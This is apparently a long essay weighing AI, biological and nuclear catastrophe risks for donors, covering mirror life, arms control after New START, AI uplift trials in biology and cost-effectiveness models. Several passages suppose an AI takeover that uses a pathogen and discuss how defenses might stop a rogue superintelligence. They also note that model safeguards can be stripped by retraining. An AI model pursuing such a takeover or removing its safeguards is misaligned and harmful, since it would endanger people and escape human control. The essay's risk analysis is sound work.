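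Mirror life is a good answer to the complaint that nobody will name a threat, but it supports only a small part of Cotra's 1–3% figure. Snyder-Beattie now puts the chance that mirror life will cause extinction at about 0.25%, between a twelfth and a quarter of that figure. In his later post, he also writes that biological threats are unlikely to cause extinction directly. He thinks most of the existential risk is indirect, such as a collapse from which civilization cannot recover or an AI that uses a pathogen to take over. Cotra's figure probably leaves out such a takeover, so much of it must come from scenarios less specific than mirror life.

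The response to mirror life shows what early work can achieve. At a meeting in February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose mirror bacteria as a promising idea for the US National Science Foundation to fund, according to Stephen Ornes's article *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. The foundation later gave about $4 million for research. Ornes also reports that in 2019 Coefficient Giving began funding Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study biosecurity, including the dangers of mirror life.

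In December 2024, a group of prominent scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror organisms and published a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* says several of them had seen creating such organisms as a long-term goal, but changed their minds after studying the risks. Nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists and policymakers met in Paris in June 2025 to discuss what to do next. Members of the group wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

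Snyder-Beattie guesses that this agreement reduced the risk by a factor of two to four, though his own figures, a fall from 1–2% to 0.25%, imply a factor of four to eight. Either would be a large reduction for a few grants and several years of scientists' time. But he helped fund the work he is judging, and the scientists might have recognized the danger later without him.

Mirror life was also an unusually easy case. The technology was at least a decade away, few laboratories were working toward it, and no company was making money from it. Researchers could give up the goal of creating mirror bacteria and keep working on mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs. AI companies, by contrast, would have to give up products that already earn billions of dollars.

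Even the agreement on mirror life may not last. Scientists still have to decide how close to a mirror cell their research can go. A mirror ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins, would not be dangerous by itself, but it would make the whole organism easier to build. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that most experts think mirror life is one to three decades away, though the Harvard geneticist George Church believes that a mischievous person could already start from published work. Cost is still a barrier, which some scientists put at around $500 million. Aum Shinrikyo spent about $3 million a year on its chemical and biological weapons.

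Participants at the Paris meeting concluded that self-regulation would not be enough, according to The Debrief. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a report from the research organization RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advise the United States to start work on laws and treaties now because both take a long time. They regard medical countermeasures and other defenses as a limited fallback. Masks and clean rooms might keep people alive after a release, but they would not protect forests or wild animals.

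## Whether more effort would reduce nuclear risk

People outside government have worked to reduce nuclear risk since the early Cold War, so this field should have the best evidence of what extra effort achieves. Arms controllers can point to treaties, smaller arsenals and a programme that secured Soviet weapons. It is harder to show how much of this would have happened without their work, and some of the gains have not lasted. Efforts to limit a nuclear war or survive its aftermath have less of a record, but some of them don't require agreement from the governments that own the weapons.

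### The record of outside experts

In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, Michael Krepon, who co-founded the Washington think tank the Stimson Center, credits foundation-backed experts with much of the success of arms control. He writes that academics developed most of the theory of arms control at the start of the Kennedy administration, and that campaigners called for deep cuts in nuclear forces before Ronald Reagan adopted the goal. He also thinks a treaty to end nuclear testing would have been inconceivable without intense outside support.

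Krepon's best example is from 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up and its nuclear weapons were spread across Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. He says nobody had a plan for securing them until experts at Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution devised one. Congress then paid for a programme, known as Nunn-Lugar after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that helped the new countries guard and dismantle the weapons. Officials might have come up with something similar, but the experts had a specific plan ready when a delay could have been disastrous.

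It is less clear how much credit philanthropy deserves for the rest. Krepon names the MacArthur Foundation and Carnegie Corporation as the main backers. But he dates MacArthur's help from the 1970s, and Carnegie's nuclear programme is about four decades old, so neither can explain what academics achieved under Kennedy. The end of the Cold War is also an obvious alternative explanation for the deep cuts. And Krepon was not a neutral observer, since MacArthur had supported his organization and his book on the history of arms control.

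Toma lists three more recent successes: a series of summits on protecting nuclear material, the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, and New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals. But Toma acknowledges that much of the evidence for such claims is correlational, because politicians seldom admit that a campaign changed their vote. The United States left the Iran agreement in 2018, and New START expired in 2026.

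A treaty can be worth having even if it eventually lapses. New START was in force for fifteen years. If outside campaigners raised the chance that the US Senate would approve it by 10 percentage points, they deserve credit for the equivalent of 18 months of its benefits.

Krepon also counts every year without a nuclear catastrophe as a success for grantmakers. This is weak evidence that grants work, because a year without nuclear war is the most likely result whatever foundations do. If the risk would have been 1% a year without philanthropy, and grants halved it, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for forty years would have risen from 67% to 82%. Grants that effective would make that outcome only about 1.2 times as likely as grants that did nothing.

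But an effect far too small to detect could still justify the money. MacArthur gave about $590 million to nuclear work, including its final grants. If that lowered the chance of a war that would kill 100 million people by 1 in 10,000, it saved 10,000 lives in expectation, at $59,000 each. The US government routinely spends millions of dollars to prevent a single death. We therefore can't tell from the record whether nuclear philanthropy was a good or bad investment.

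### Why MacArthur left

In 2015 the MacArthur Foundation made nuclear security one of its "Big Bets", programmes meant to achieve transformative change within a limited time. Countries had cut their warheads from about 70,000 at the height of the Cold War to fewer than 16,000, but they had not made similar cuts to their stocks of weapons-usable material, mainly highly enriched uranium and plutonium. These stocks were enough for tens of thousands more weapons. The foundation aimed to end production of this material and eliminate the stockpiles.

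It gave about $100 million in grants between 2015 and 2020. The grants supported work on US-Russia relations, US weapons policy, Congress's ability to deal with nuclear issues, the nuclear fuel trade, and tensions between countries with and without nuclear weapons.

ORS Impact, an outside evaluator, assessed the programme in 2020. It found that the grantees had produced credible policy proposals, contributed to small decreases in the production and storage of nuclear material, and helped keep governments talking. However, in the political conditions of the time, it saw no "line of sight" from the foundation's grants to either a stronger and more stable system of nuclear agreements by 2025 or a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030.

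MacArthur announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. Its final $30 million programme, which ended in 2023, helped a few important organizations keep going and tried to bring a wider range of people into nuclear policy. It also paid for research that challenged deterrence theory and work on the security risks of building more nuclear power plants to fight climate change.

Many people in the field thought MacArthur had drawn the wrong conclusion. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* asked why the foundation had not simply changed its goal and moved the money to nuclear work with better prospects. The association was getting $400,000 a year from MacArthur, a quarter of its budget. Krepon argued more broadly that big problems are hard to eradicate and that good grantmaking makes them smaller. He noted that MacArthur's new leaders had chosen to work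 on homelessness, which would also persist.

The critics are right that missing this goal is weak evidence about tractability. Governments agreed in 1995 to negotiate a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons and have made almost no progress since, and eliminating the existing stockpiles would be harder still. MacArthur's grants, about $17 million a year, added less than 1% to what governments and donors spent on nuclear security. If each doubling of spending solves 10% of a problem, which is Kwa's baseline, the grants would solve about 0.1% of it. If only private money counts, MacArthur raised the total by nearly half, which would solve between 5% and 6%. Either result would fall far short of eliminating the stockpiles, as MacArthur wanted to do.

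But a foundation can reasonably leave a field that is tractable by this definition if it thinks its money would do more elsewhere. The Arms Control Association's statement did not say which other nuclear goals had a clear line of sight. If every year without a catastrophe counts as a success, as under Krepon's standard, a foundation could never learn from the results that it should stop.

Events so far have also matched MacArthur's pessimism. The nuclear agreements were weaker in 2025 than when the foundation started, and they weakened further in 2026. MacArthur's departure may have contributed a little.

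### Few decision-makers and disputed measures

Preventing nuclear war mostly means changing the policies of nine governments. Toma points out that one country is unlikely to make steady progress unless others make similar moves. In the United States, the president alone can order a launch, so a campaign could persuade most of the public and much of Congress and still fail because the president disagreed.

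Outsiders also have little access to the people who make nuclear plans. In the discussion of Rockwell's post, Jackson Wagner guessed that this was the biggest immediate obstacle for effective altruists. He said that effective altruists in the San Francisco area attend some of the same parties as AI researchers, but that he knew no officers in the US military's nuclear command or China's missile forces. His point applies more to one group of donors than to the whole field, which includes many former officials. Even those officials have much less access in Beijing and Moscow than in Washington.

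Toma thinks the field has also neglected some common ways of gaining political influence. In 2022 Toma knew of only two groups focused on nuclear weapons that supported election candidates or lobbied. Toma could recall just one case in 15 years of nuclear experts hiring a public relations firm to help with their message, which was for the successful New START campaign. One success proves little, but it suggests that the field might achieve more than it has in the past if it had more money and fewer restrictions on how to use it. Many donors avoid funding political work because American tax law does not let them deduct political donations or money for lobbying.

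Experts also disagree about whether some measures would help. The United States keeps about 400 nuclear missiles in underground silos, mostly on the northern Great Plains. Their positions are fixed and well known, so a president who believed that Russia had launched an attack would have only minutes to fire them before they were destroyed. Giving them up would remove that pressure, making a false alarm less likely to start a war. But some strategists value the silos as a "sponge", because Russia would have to use hundreds of warheads on them that it could otherwise aim at cities or military bases elsewhere.

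If giving up the silos made war 10% less likely but 20% deadlier, the expected number of deaths would rise by 8%. If it made war 20% less likely but 10% deadlier, the number would fall by 12%. Nobody can measure either effect well enough to tell which case is closer to the truth. Wagner suspected that such puzzles were even more common in nuclear policy than in AI safety or biosecurity.

In the same discussion, David Manheim claimed that experts largely agree little can be done "other than on the margin". People at Founders Pledge replied that the field had plenty of good projects and too little money for them. These views are less opposed than they sound, because a small reduction in a very large risk can be worth a lot.

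### Arms control after New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The treaty also let each country inspect the other up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Covid-19 halted the inspections in 2020, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, each country relied mostly on its own intelligence to judge whether the other was complying.

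In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for a year after it expired, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. But he did not accept the offer. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in decades. Trump called for a new, "modernized" treaty instead.

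After New START expired, it no longer bound the United States or Russia. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms control podcast, mentioned a reported understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports a senior American official as saying that the United States could deploy reserve warheads if the president chose. It also quotes China's disarmament ambassador as saying that China would not join disarmament talks at this stage.

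The halt in nuclear testing is also under strain. In late 2025 Trump ordered the military to start testing nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries. Lewis and Stein could not tell whether he meant nuclear explosions or only missile tests (*A Return to Nuclear Testing*, 2025). American officials accuse China of testing in secret. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment that used ordinary explosives underground to learn how to detect such hidden tests.

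On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, the first three-way summit of its kind. They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". But as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes, they set out no steps toward limiting their arsenals.

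The dialogue seems unlikely to achieve much. The five original nuclear powers made the same statement in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. The United States then broke off its strategic stability talks with Russia. China declined to continue its own talks with the United States after one meeting in November 2023, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

China also has more basic objections than Taiwan. Russia has 5,420 warheads, the United States 5,042 and China 620, according to 2026 figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute cited in the Turkish news article *Trump, Şi ve Putin'in nükleer diyalog deklarasyonu başlık sayılarını gündeme taşıdı*. Freezing arsenals at their present size would leave Russia and the United States each with more than eight times as many warheads as China. *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis from Portal Obronny,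 adds that China relies on secrecy to protect its smaller force from a first strike. Inspections that would reassure the United States could also show it what to target. If this is right, a better offer from another country will not be enough to make China accept verified limits.

Less ambitious agreements may be possible. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China notify one another before launching certain missiles or space rockets, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. Russia already has such agreements with the other two, and China voluntarily gave warning of two missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. Later, all three might agree to New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach anyway. Without inspections, though, such a deal could collapse as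 soon as one country suspected another of cheating.

Donors cannot make the three leaders agree, but they can pay experts to work out the details in advance, such as how to verify a limit without revealing where China keeps its missiles. Most of these plans will probably go unused. The 1991 plan for Soviet weapons is a reason to write them anyway, since political opportunities can appear suddenly and pass before anyone has time to write a plan from scratch.

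### Limiting a war and surviving it

Halving either the likelihood or the severity of nuclear war would halve the expected harm. About 4,000 warheads are deployed on missiles and aircraft worldwide, so a war that stopped after ten explosions would be terrible, but far less destructive than one in which both sides fired everything they could.

Christian Ruhl, who studies global catastrophic risks at Founders Pledge, has argued that nuclear philanthropists focus on preventing the first explosion and neglect what could happen afterward. This may be partly because many people assume any nuclear war would end civilization, so they see no point in planning for one. Others find such planning distasteful or dangerous.

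If donors spent ten times as much on prevention as on damage limitation, the next dollar would do about ten times as much good in damage limitation, assuming the two are equally important and tractable. Governments also fund warning centers and emergency planning, so damage limitation is most clearly neglected in private funding.

Founders Pledge has studied crisis channels, among other measures. These channels can help before and during a war by letting leaders explain an accident, deny an attack or arrange a ceasefire. The United States and Russia have nuclear risk reduction centers that operate around the clock. On 11 September 2001 the United States used its center to assure the Kremlin that American forces were not on alert against Russia. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that China set up a similar center.

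A channel is useful only if the other side answers. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. During a nuclear war, the equipment might also fail, and whoever answered might not have the authority to stop the fighting. Donors can pay for research on equipment that would survive a nuclear war and on how leaders might agree to end one, but governments have to adopt the results.

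Other proposals would limit escalation directly. Countries could agree not to attack one another's command centers, so that someone could still order a ceasefire. They could also plan to spare cities even after the first nuclear strikes. Leaders might ignore such plans during a war, and they may be reluctant to discuss them beforehand because a threat to respond with restraint could look like weakness.

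Preparing to feed survivors depends less on the nuclear-armed governments. Toma cites a 2019 study of a war in which India used 100 nuclear weapons and Pakistan used 150. The study projected that sunlight at the earth's surface would fall by 20–35%, temperatures by 2–5°C and rainfall by 15–30%, and that recovery would take more than ten years. Other models predict much less cooling. In the worst cases, hunger could kill more people than the explosions, and many of those who starved would be in countries that took no part in the war.

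Farmers could switch to crops that tolerate cold or move production toward the tropics. People could also eat grain that normally goes to livestock, grow more seaweed, and make sugar from wood or protein from bacteria fed on natural gas. Engineers can test most of these methods today, and a country without nuclear weapons could prepare to use them without anyone else's permission. Denkenberger considers this work more neglected than AI safety, and he cites calculations that suggest it is about as cost-effective.

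Distribution may be the harder problem. A method that produces enough calories for everyone does little good if governments ban food exports, ships have no fuel, or people cannot afford the food. Researchers can test the technology in pilot factories, but they cannot test how countries would treat one another after a nuclear war. The preparations would also be useful after a huge volcanic eruption, which could block sunlight in the same way.

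The main objection to damage limitation is that it could make nuclear war more likely. Leaders who expect their country to survive might take more risks in a crisis. A rival might also see new shelters as a sign that the country was planning to strike first and preparing for retaliation. Plans for keeping a nuclear war limited could have a similar effect, by making a small nuclear strike seem usable. Krepon describes deterrence as dangerous on purpose, because it cannot deter anyone without threatening them. Anything that makes nuclear war less destructive could, in principle, weaken that threat.

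This objection is weaker the more lives the preparations would save. If they cut the expected deaths in a war by 20%, they would do net harm only if they made such a war more than 25% more likely. But if a measure cut deaths by only 2%, making war about 2% more likely would cancel its benefit. There is little direct evidence of how leaders would react, so donors have to judge each measure by whom it protects and how a rival would see it.

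Emergency food seems among the measures least likely to encourage nuclear war. A president deciding whether to launch would still expect to lose cities, soldiers and perhaps the government itself, so plans to farm seaweed in Indonesia would probably not change the decision. Crisis channels are also unlikely to encourage war, since they make it easier to avoid. The worry is more serious for shelters that protect a nuclear-armed country's population, and most serious for plans to fight a limited nuclear war.

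## How the risks overlap and how time changes the comparison

A single catastrophe could involve two of these risks, such as an AI system releasing a virus, but most comparisons give each risk a separate estimate and budget. A respirator would protect people equally well whether a terrorist, an army or an AI system released the virus. Advanced AI might also worsen or end the biological and nuclear risks, so the value of working on them depends partly on how soon advanced AI arrives.

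### Counting a shared risk once or twice

Suppose, to take invented figures, that the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and biology together is 12%:

| Route to catastrophe | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI takeover without a pathogen | 8% |
| AI takeover using a pathogen | 2% |
| People using AI to make a pathogen | 1% |
| People making a pathogen without AI | 1% |

Assigning every case involving AI to AI risk gives 11% for AI and 1% for biology. Assigning every case involving a pathogen to biological risk gives 8% for AI and 4% for biology. Counting the shared cases under both gives 11% and 4%, which add up to more than the total risk. AI is therefore 11 times as important as biology under the first method, twice as important under the second and 2.75 times as important under the third. If biology were five times as neglected as AI and equally tractable, the next dollar should go to AI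 under the first method and to biology under the other two.

Counting shared cases under both fields is correct when choosing the next project, because each project's benefit includes every catastrophe it could prevent. But adding those benefits together overstates what the projects would achieve jointly. If safeguards on AI models would prevent half of the shared risk, and respirators would independently prevent half, the two together would prevent three-quarters of it. Whichever came second would remove a quarter of the original shared risk, instead of the half it would have removed alone.

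Spending raises the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked. The staff who build such safeguards work on AI safety, but they are trying to prevent biological attacks. Someone who counts AI-aided attacks as biological risk should also count this work as biosecurity. If AI companies spent $65 million a year on it, the amount Coefficient Giving committed to biosecurity in 2025, biology would look about half as neglected among private funders.

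### Lifland's questions to Cotra

When Eli Lifland questioned Ajeya Cotra's advice to move from AI to biosecurity, Cotra guessed that her 1–3% estimate for biology left out cases where an AI uses a pathogen to take over. Biological defenses could help in those cases too, so she thought her comparison favored AI somewhat, but not hugely, because pathogens are only one path to takeover.

The effect could be larger than she suggested. At the midpoints of her ranges, the risk is 25% from AI and 2% from biology. If a tenth of the AI risk came from takeovers that use pathogens, biological defenses would apply to 4.5 percentage points of risk instead of 2. AI would then be about 5.6 times as important as biology, down from 12.5 times. But if an AI that could not use a pathogen succeeded in another way half the time, AI would be about 7.7 times as important.

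Lifland also asked whether the biology figure allowed for the possibility that superintelligence arrives soon. Cotra said it did, and that Snyder-Beattie, her main source for the figure, expects superintelligence about as soon as she does. Lowering the 1–3% estimate because AI may arrive early would therefore make the same adjustment twice.

Lifland's objection about the value of a better future also covered extreme suffering and coups carried out with AI. He suggested working on whatever will most shape the future, especially if it may arrive soon. Cotra accepted this as a reason for people to stay in AI if they care about these effects and are well suited to working on them, but thought it did not apply to most generalists in the field.

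*Longtermists Should Work on AI* makes a stronger claim than Lifland did. It argues that no other cause has such large upsides and downsides, and that AI work would remain far more valuable than the next best option even after diminishing returns. The size of the stakes supports the first part but not the second, which depends on how much another worker or dollar would change.

Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist then at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, argued in a January 2026 interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours that biological defenses would be of some use even against a superintelligence trying to take over. Some people who worry about takeover think a superintelligence could get around all of them, but Moulange argued that it would still need DNA, a laboratory and people to work in it, and that DNA suppliers could use earlier AI models to screen its orders. Wiblin added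 that if AI improves gradually, a rogue system will be only somewhat ahead of its opponents. Each defense would then make an attack less likely to succeed, and perhaps less likely to be attempted. Biological defenses, like much alignment research, are therefore more promising against systems slightly more capable than today's than against vastly more capable ones.

### Whether AI makes biological attacks easier

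The best laboratory evidence on beginners comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. About half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without instruction on tasks that modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

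Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people with AI tended to get further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

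The trial gives little reason to think that AI models of mid-2025 could turn beginners into virologists, but it does not rule out a smaller benefit. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The work was also easier than a real attack would be, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks. But newer models might help more, as might better training than the four hours participants received.

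AI helps novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with work at a laboratory bench. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, which suggests that the novices were not using them as well as they could.

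Moulange thinks AI helps people with intermediate skills most, because complete beginners fail even with advice and top experts need little of it. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctoral-level training up to 16 hours to write instructions for recreating a known virus. Those using the model averaged 4.3 errors that would have made the procedure fail, compared with 6.6 for people using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced complete instructions.

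A later model, Claude Mythos 5, did better in a defensive exercise about protecting rice from an engineered fungus. Six teams used the model, and Anthropic reports that two of the three teams of general microbiologists beat all three teams that included plant-disease specialists. Graders estimated that the plans, which took 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But when five other teams used the model to plan a harmful release, every plan had critical gaps.

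These are small groups, tested by the company that sells the models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to run larger human trials and commission independent assessments. It also notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known biological or chemical weapons. By contrast, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a larger trial, with 527 teams, in which AI's help was below the paper's threshold for concern overall. Biology was the least worrying of the four kinds of weapon it covered. The two sets of results are hard to compare because the models, tasks and thresholds differed.

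Even if AI helps experts more, beginners could matter because there are so many of them. A reader of *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses* supposed that one person in a million wants to kill millions of people. The United States would then have about 300 such people, but only 0.2 among its 200,000 or so biology PhDs. On those numbers, experts would be the larger threat only if each was more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a beginner. That is quite possible while beginners have almost no chance of succeeding. The post's author replied that experts would gain dangerous abilities first.

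Laboratory practitioners are less worried. Olvera interviewed several for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* and argues that AI also makes bombs and cyberattacks easier, so most attackers may still prefer those to biological weapons, which are hard to aim, time and control.

If AI adds to biological risk, some of the benefit of AI safeguards should count as reducing biological risk. Safeguards can remove only the risk that AI adds, whereas masks and clean air would also help against attacks planned without AI. Moulange doubts that safeguards will last on models that anyone can download and modify. He says the most promising method, training a model without dangerous data, currently costs hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing to undo, but he expects the cost to fall to thousands within two years.

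### AI and nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence requires each country to believe that some of its weapons would survive an attack. AI could weaken that belief by helping a rival find hidden missiles and submarines or break into command systems. China might have the most to fear, since its smaller force depends partly on secrecy. A government might also consider war if it thought a rival was about to gain an overwhelming lead in AI.

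Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group, suggests that war between great powers may be especially likely just before superintelligence. The danger might fall afterwards, because one country has become dominant or AI has helped rivals reach a stable agreement.

Some people guess that AI-related causes account for most of the risk of nuclear war over the next few decades, though they admit they have little to base this on. Counting even half of the nuclear risk as AI risk could change the ranking. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 4% for nuclear weapons and about 2% for AI. If half of the nuclear risk came from AI, and their AI figure did not already include it, counting it as AI risk would give 2% for nuclear weapons and about 4% for AI.

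This change in labels would not affect anyone's safety. For example, if the US-China channel for AI incidents makes nuclear war less likely, a donor can count that benefit whichever field the channel belongs to.

### Early and late AI

Transformative AI is AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If it ended the danger of nuclear war, for better or worse, work on nuclear risk would matter mainly before then. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* contrasts people who expect human-level AI within about five years with others who expect it in 10 or 20. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050, using a demanding definition of such AI and assuming it arrives this century.

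An example in which AI arrives in either five or 25 years shows how much the date matters. If the chance of nuclear war is p each year, the chance of at least one war in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table assumes p is 0.5%.

| | AI in five years | AI in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear war before AI | 2.5% | 11.8% |
| Reduction from halving the yearly risk now | 1.2 points | 5.7 points |
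| Reduction from halving it after ten years | None | 3.4 points |

Early AI removes nearly four-fifths of the value of the immediate project and all of the value of the slow one. It can also reduce the value of biological projects. If only the first five years mattered, Snyder-Beattie's $500 million stockpile of respirators would cost $100 million for each year of protection, two to four times the yearly cost over its full life. An agreement against mirror life would also lose value if the technology were still decades away when AI arrived, although Moulange notes that some biologists fear AI could bring mirror life within ten years.

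If AI is near, AI safety work that is slow to produce results also loses value. Forethought's examples include recruiting high school students, supporting politicians early in their careers, and building up the field in China. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques become more valuable.

The prospect of early AI is a better argument for an experienced person to work on AI now than for a donor to give the field another billion dollars. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers can probably do the most to prevent a takeover if AI arrives around 2027. Donors may have more influence if it arrives around 2035, because organizations need time to hire people and use large grants well.

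The example also assumes that the yearly nuclear risk stays the same. If the approach of advanced AI raised it to 2%, the chance of war over five years would be 9.6%, about the same as over 20 years at 0.5%. Biological risk may be rising too. Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic at 1–2% in 2026 and expected it to increase significantly in the coming years. Anyone who expects advanced AI to arrive early, with a dangerous period beforehand, should favor nuclear and biological defenses that work quickly rather than abandon those fields.

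People can also try to change when superintelligence arrives. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that delaying it gives researchers longer to work on alignment but leaves humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. Ord's estimates for engineered pathogens and nuclear war add up to 3.4% over a century, or about 0.03 percentage points a year. On those figures, if a year's delay did not make the other dangers worse, it would reduce total risk as long as it cut AI risk by more than about 0.03 percentage points. Successfully slowing AI would also make long-term work on reducing biological and nuclear risk more valuable.

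### If AI is late or leaves the other dangers in place

Predictions that a technology will soon remake the world can be wrong. In 1951 Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. Nuclear weapons led to none of these, and older methods of diplomacy remained useful. AI may turn out differently, but it could also spread slowly, or transform software and science well before it changes how governments behave.

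Advanced AI might not end biological and nuclear risk even if it arrives soon. It might design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to make and distribute it. Nuclear rivals would both have AI, and better advice from it would not necessarily make either willing to accept inspections.

Preventing a disaster before AI arrives could also improve what happens afterward. In *Near-term focus, robustness, and flow-through effects*, a participant who had compared emergency food with AI safety said the analysis looked only about 20 years ahead, partly because nuclear war would be a danger for fewer years if AI came early. But the participant added that a nuclear war that did not destroy civilization might still lead survivors to build AI with worse values. A calculation that stops when AI arrives leaves out this harm.

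Donors can average over several possible dates. Suppose there is an even chance that AI ends the nuclear danger in five years, and otherwise the danger continues for 25 years, either because AI is late or because it changes little. The project that takes ten years would then reduce the chance of war by an average of 1.7 points, half of its effect if the danger continues for 25 years. The immediate project would reduce it by an average of about 3.5 points.

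## What the combined calculations show

Several people have compared the fields directly by multiplying estimates of risk, effectiveness and cost, and their results differ enormously. In one peer-reviewed model, a dollar spent preparing to feed people through a nuclear winter probably does more for the long-term future than a dollar spent on AI safety. In another calculation, AI poses about 60 million times as much extinction risk as nuclear war per dollar already going to each problem. The results differ mainly because they rest on different estimates of how much lasting damage a nuclear war would do.

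### Emergency food against AI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares AI safety with work on foods that people could produce with little or no sunlight. It uses one model with two sets of inputs. The survey version uses inputs from Denkenberger, his earlier work and a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes. The expert version uses inputs from a single co-author, Anders Sandberg. The table gives the averages.

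| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of planning and research | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years the preparations stay useful | 20 | 75 |
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war between the US and Russia | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the preparations would prevent | 30% | 20% |

In the model, Sandberg's averages put the chance of war at 0.5% a year over 75 years and the resulting loss at 7% of humanity's long-term potential. Preparation would prevent 20% of that loss. Multiplied together, these figures give a gain of about 0.5% of humanity's long-term potential, at a cost of $40 million.

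Both versions use the same estimates for AI safety. They put the average existential risk from AI at about 5% and assume that 500 people will be working on safety when dangerous systems arrive. Doubling their work would prevent 3% of the bad outcomes. One more researcher would cost $6 million over a career and attract others, so the field would gain 2.3 people in all. After a small adjustment for diminishing returns, the $6 million would save about 0.001% of humanity's long-term potential.

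On these averages, the food programme is about 75 times as cost-effective as AI safety. The advantage is smaller in the full model, which draws each input from a wide range 32,000 times. This is probably because AI research is extremely productive in a few draws, which raises its average. The next table gives the published results, comparing the food programme with AI safety after the AI field has received $3 billion.

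| Dollar spent on food | Survey version: value relative to AI | Survey version: chance that food is better | Sandberg's version: value relative to AI | Sandberg's version: chance that food is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 times | 98% | 100 times | 99% |
| The average dollar of the programme | 20 times | 92% | 10 times | 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times | 84% | 4 times | 93% |

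The next dollar looks so cost-effective because the model assumes logarithmic returns and less than $1 million had gone directly to this work by 2022. The percentages cover only uncertainty about the inputs. Denkenberger and colleagues write that they are significantly less confident overall because they also have doubts about the model itself and about predicting the far future at all.

The survey version also implies a loss from food shortfalls that is hard to believe. Its respondents thought a sudden 10% fall in the world's food production would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 13%. With a 3% chance of such a fall each year, the expected loss over 20 years would be about 8%, which is more than the model's entire risk from AI. Sandberg put the loss from one such fall at 0.03%, over 400 times lower than the respondents' estimate. His version is more credible on this point, and it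 still favors food.

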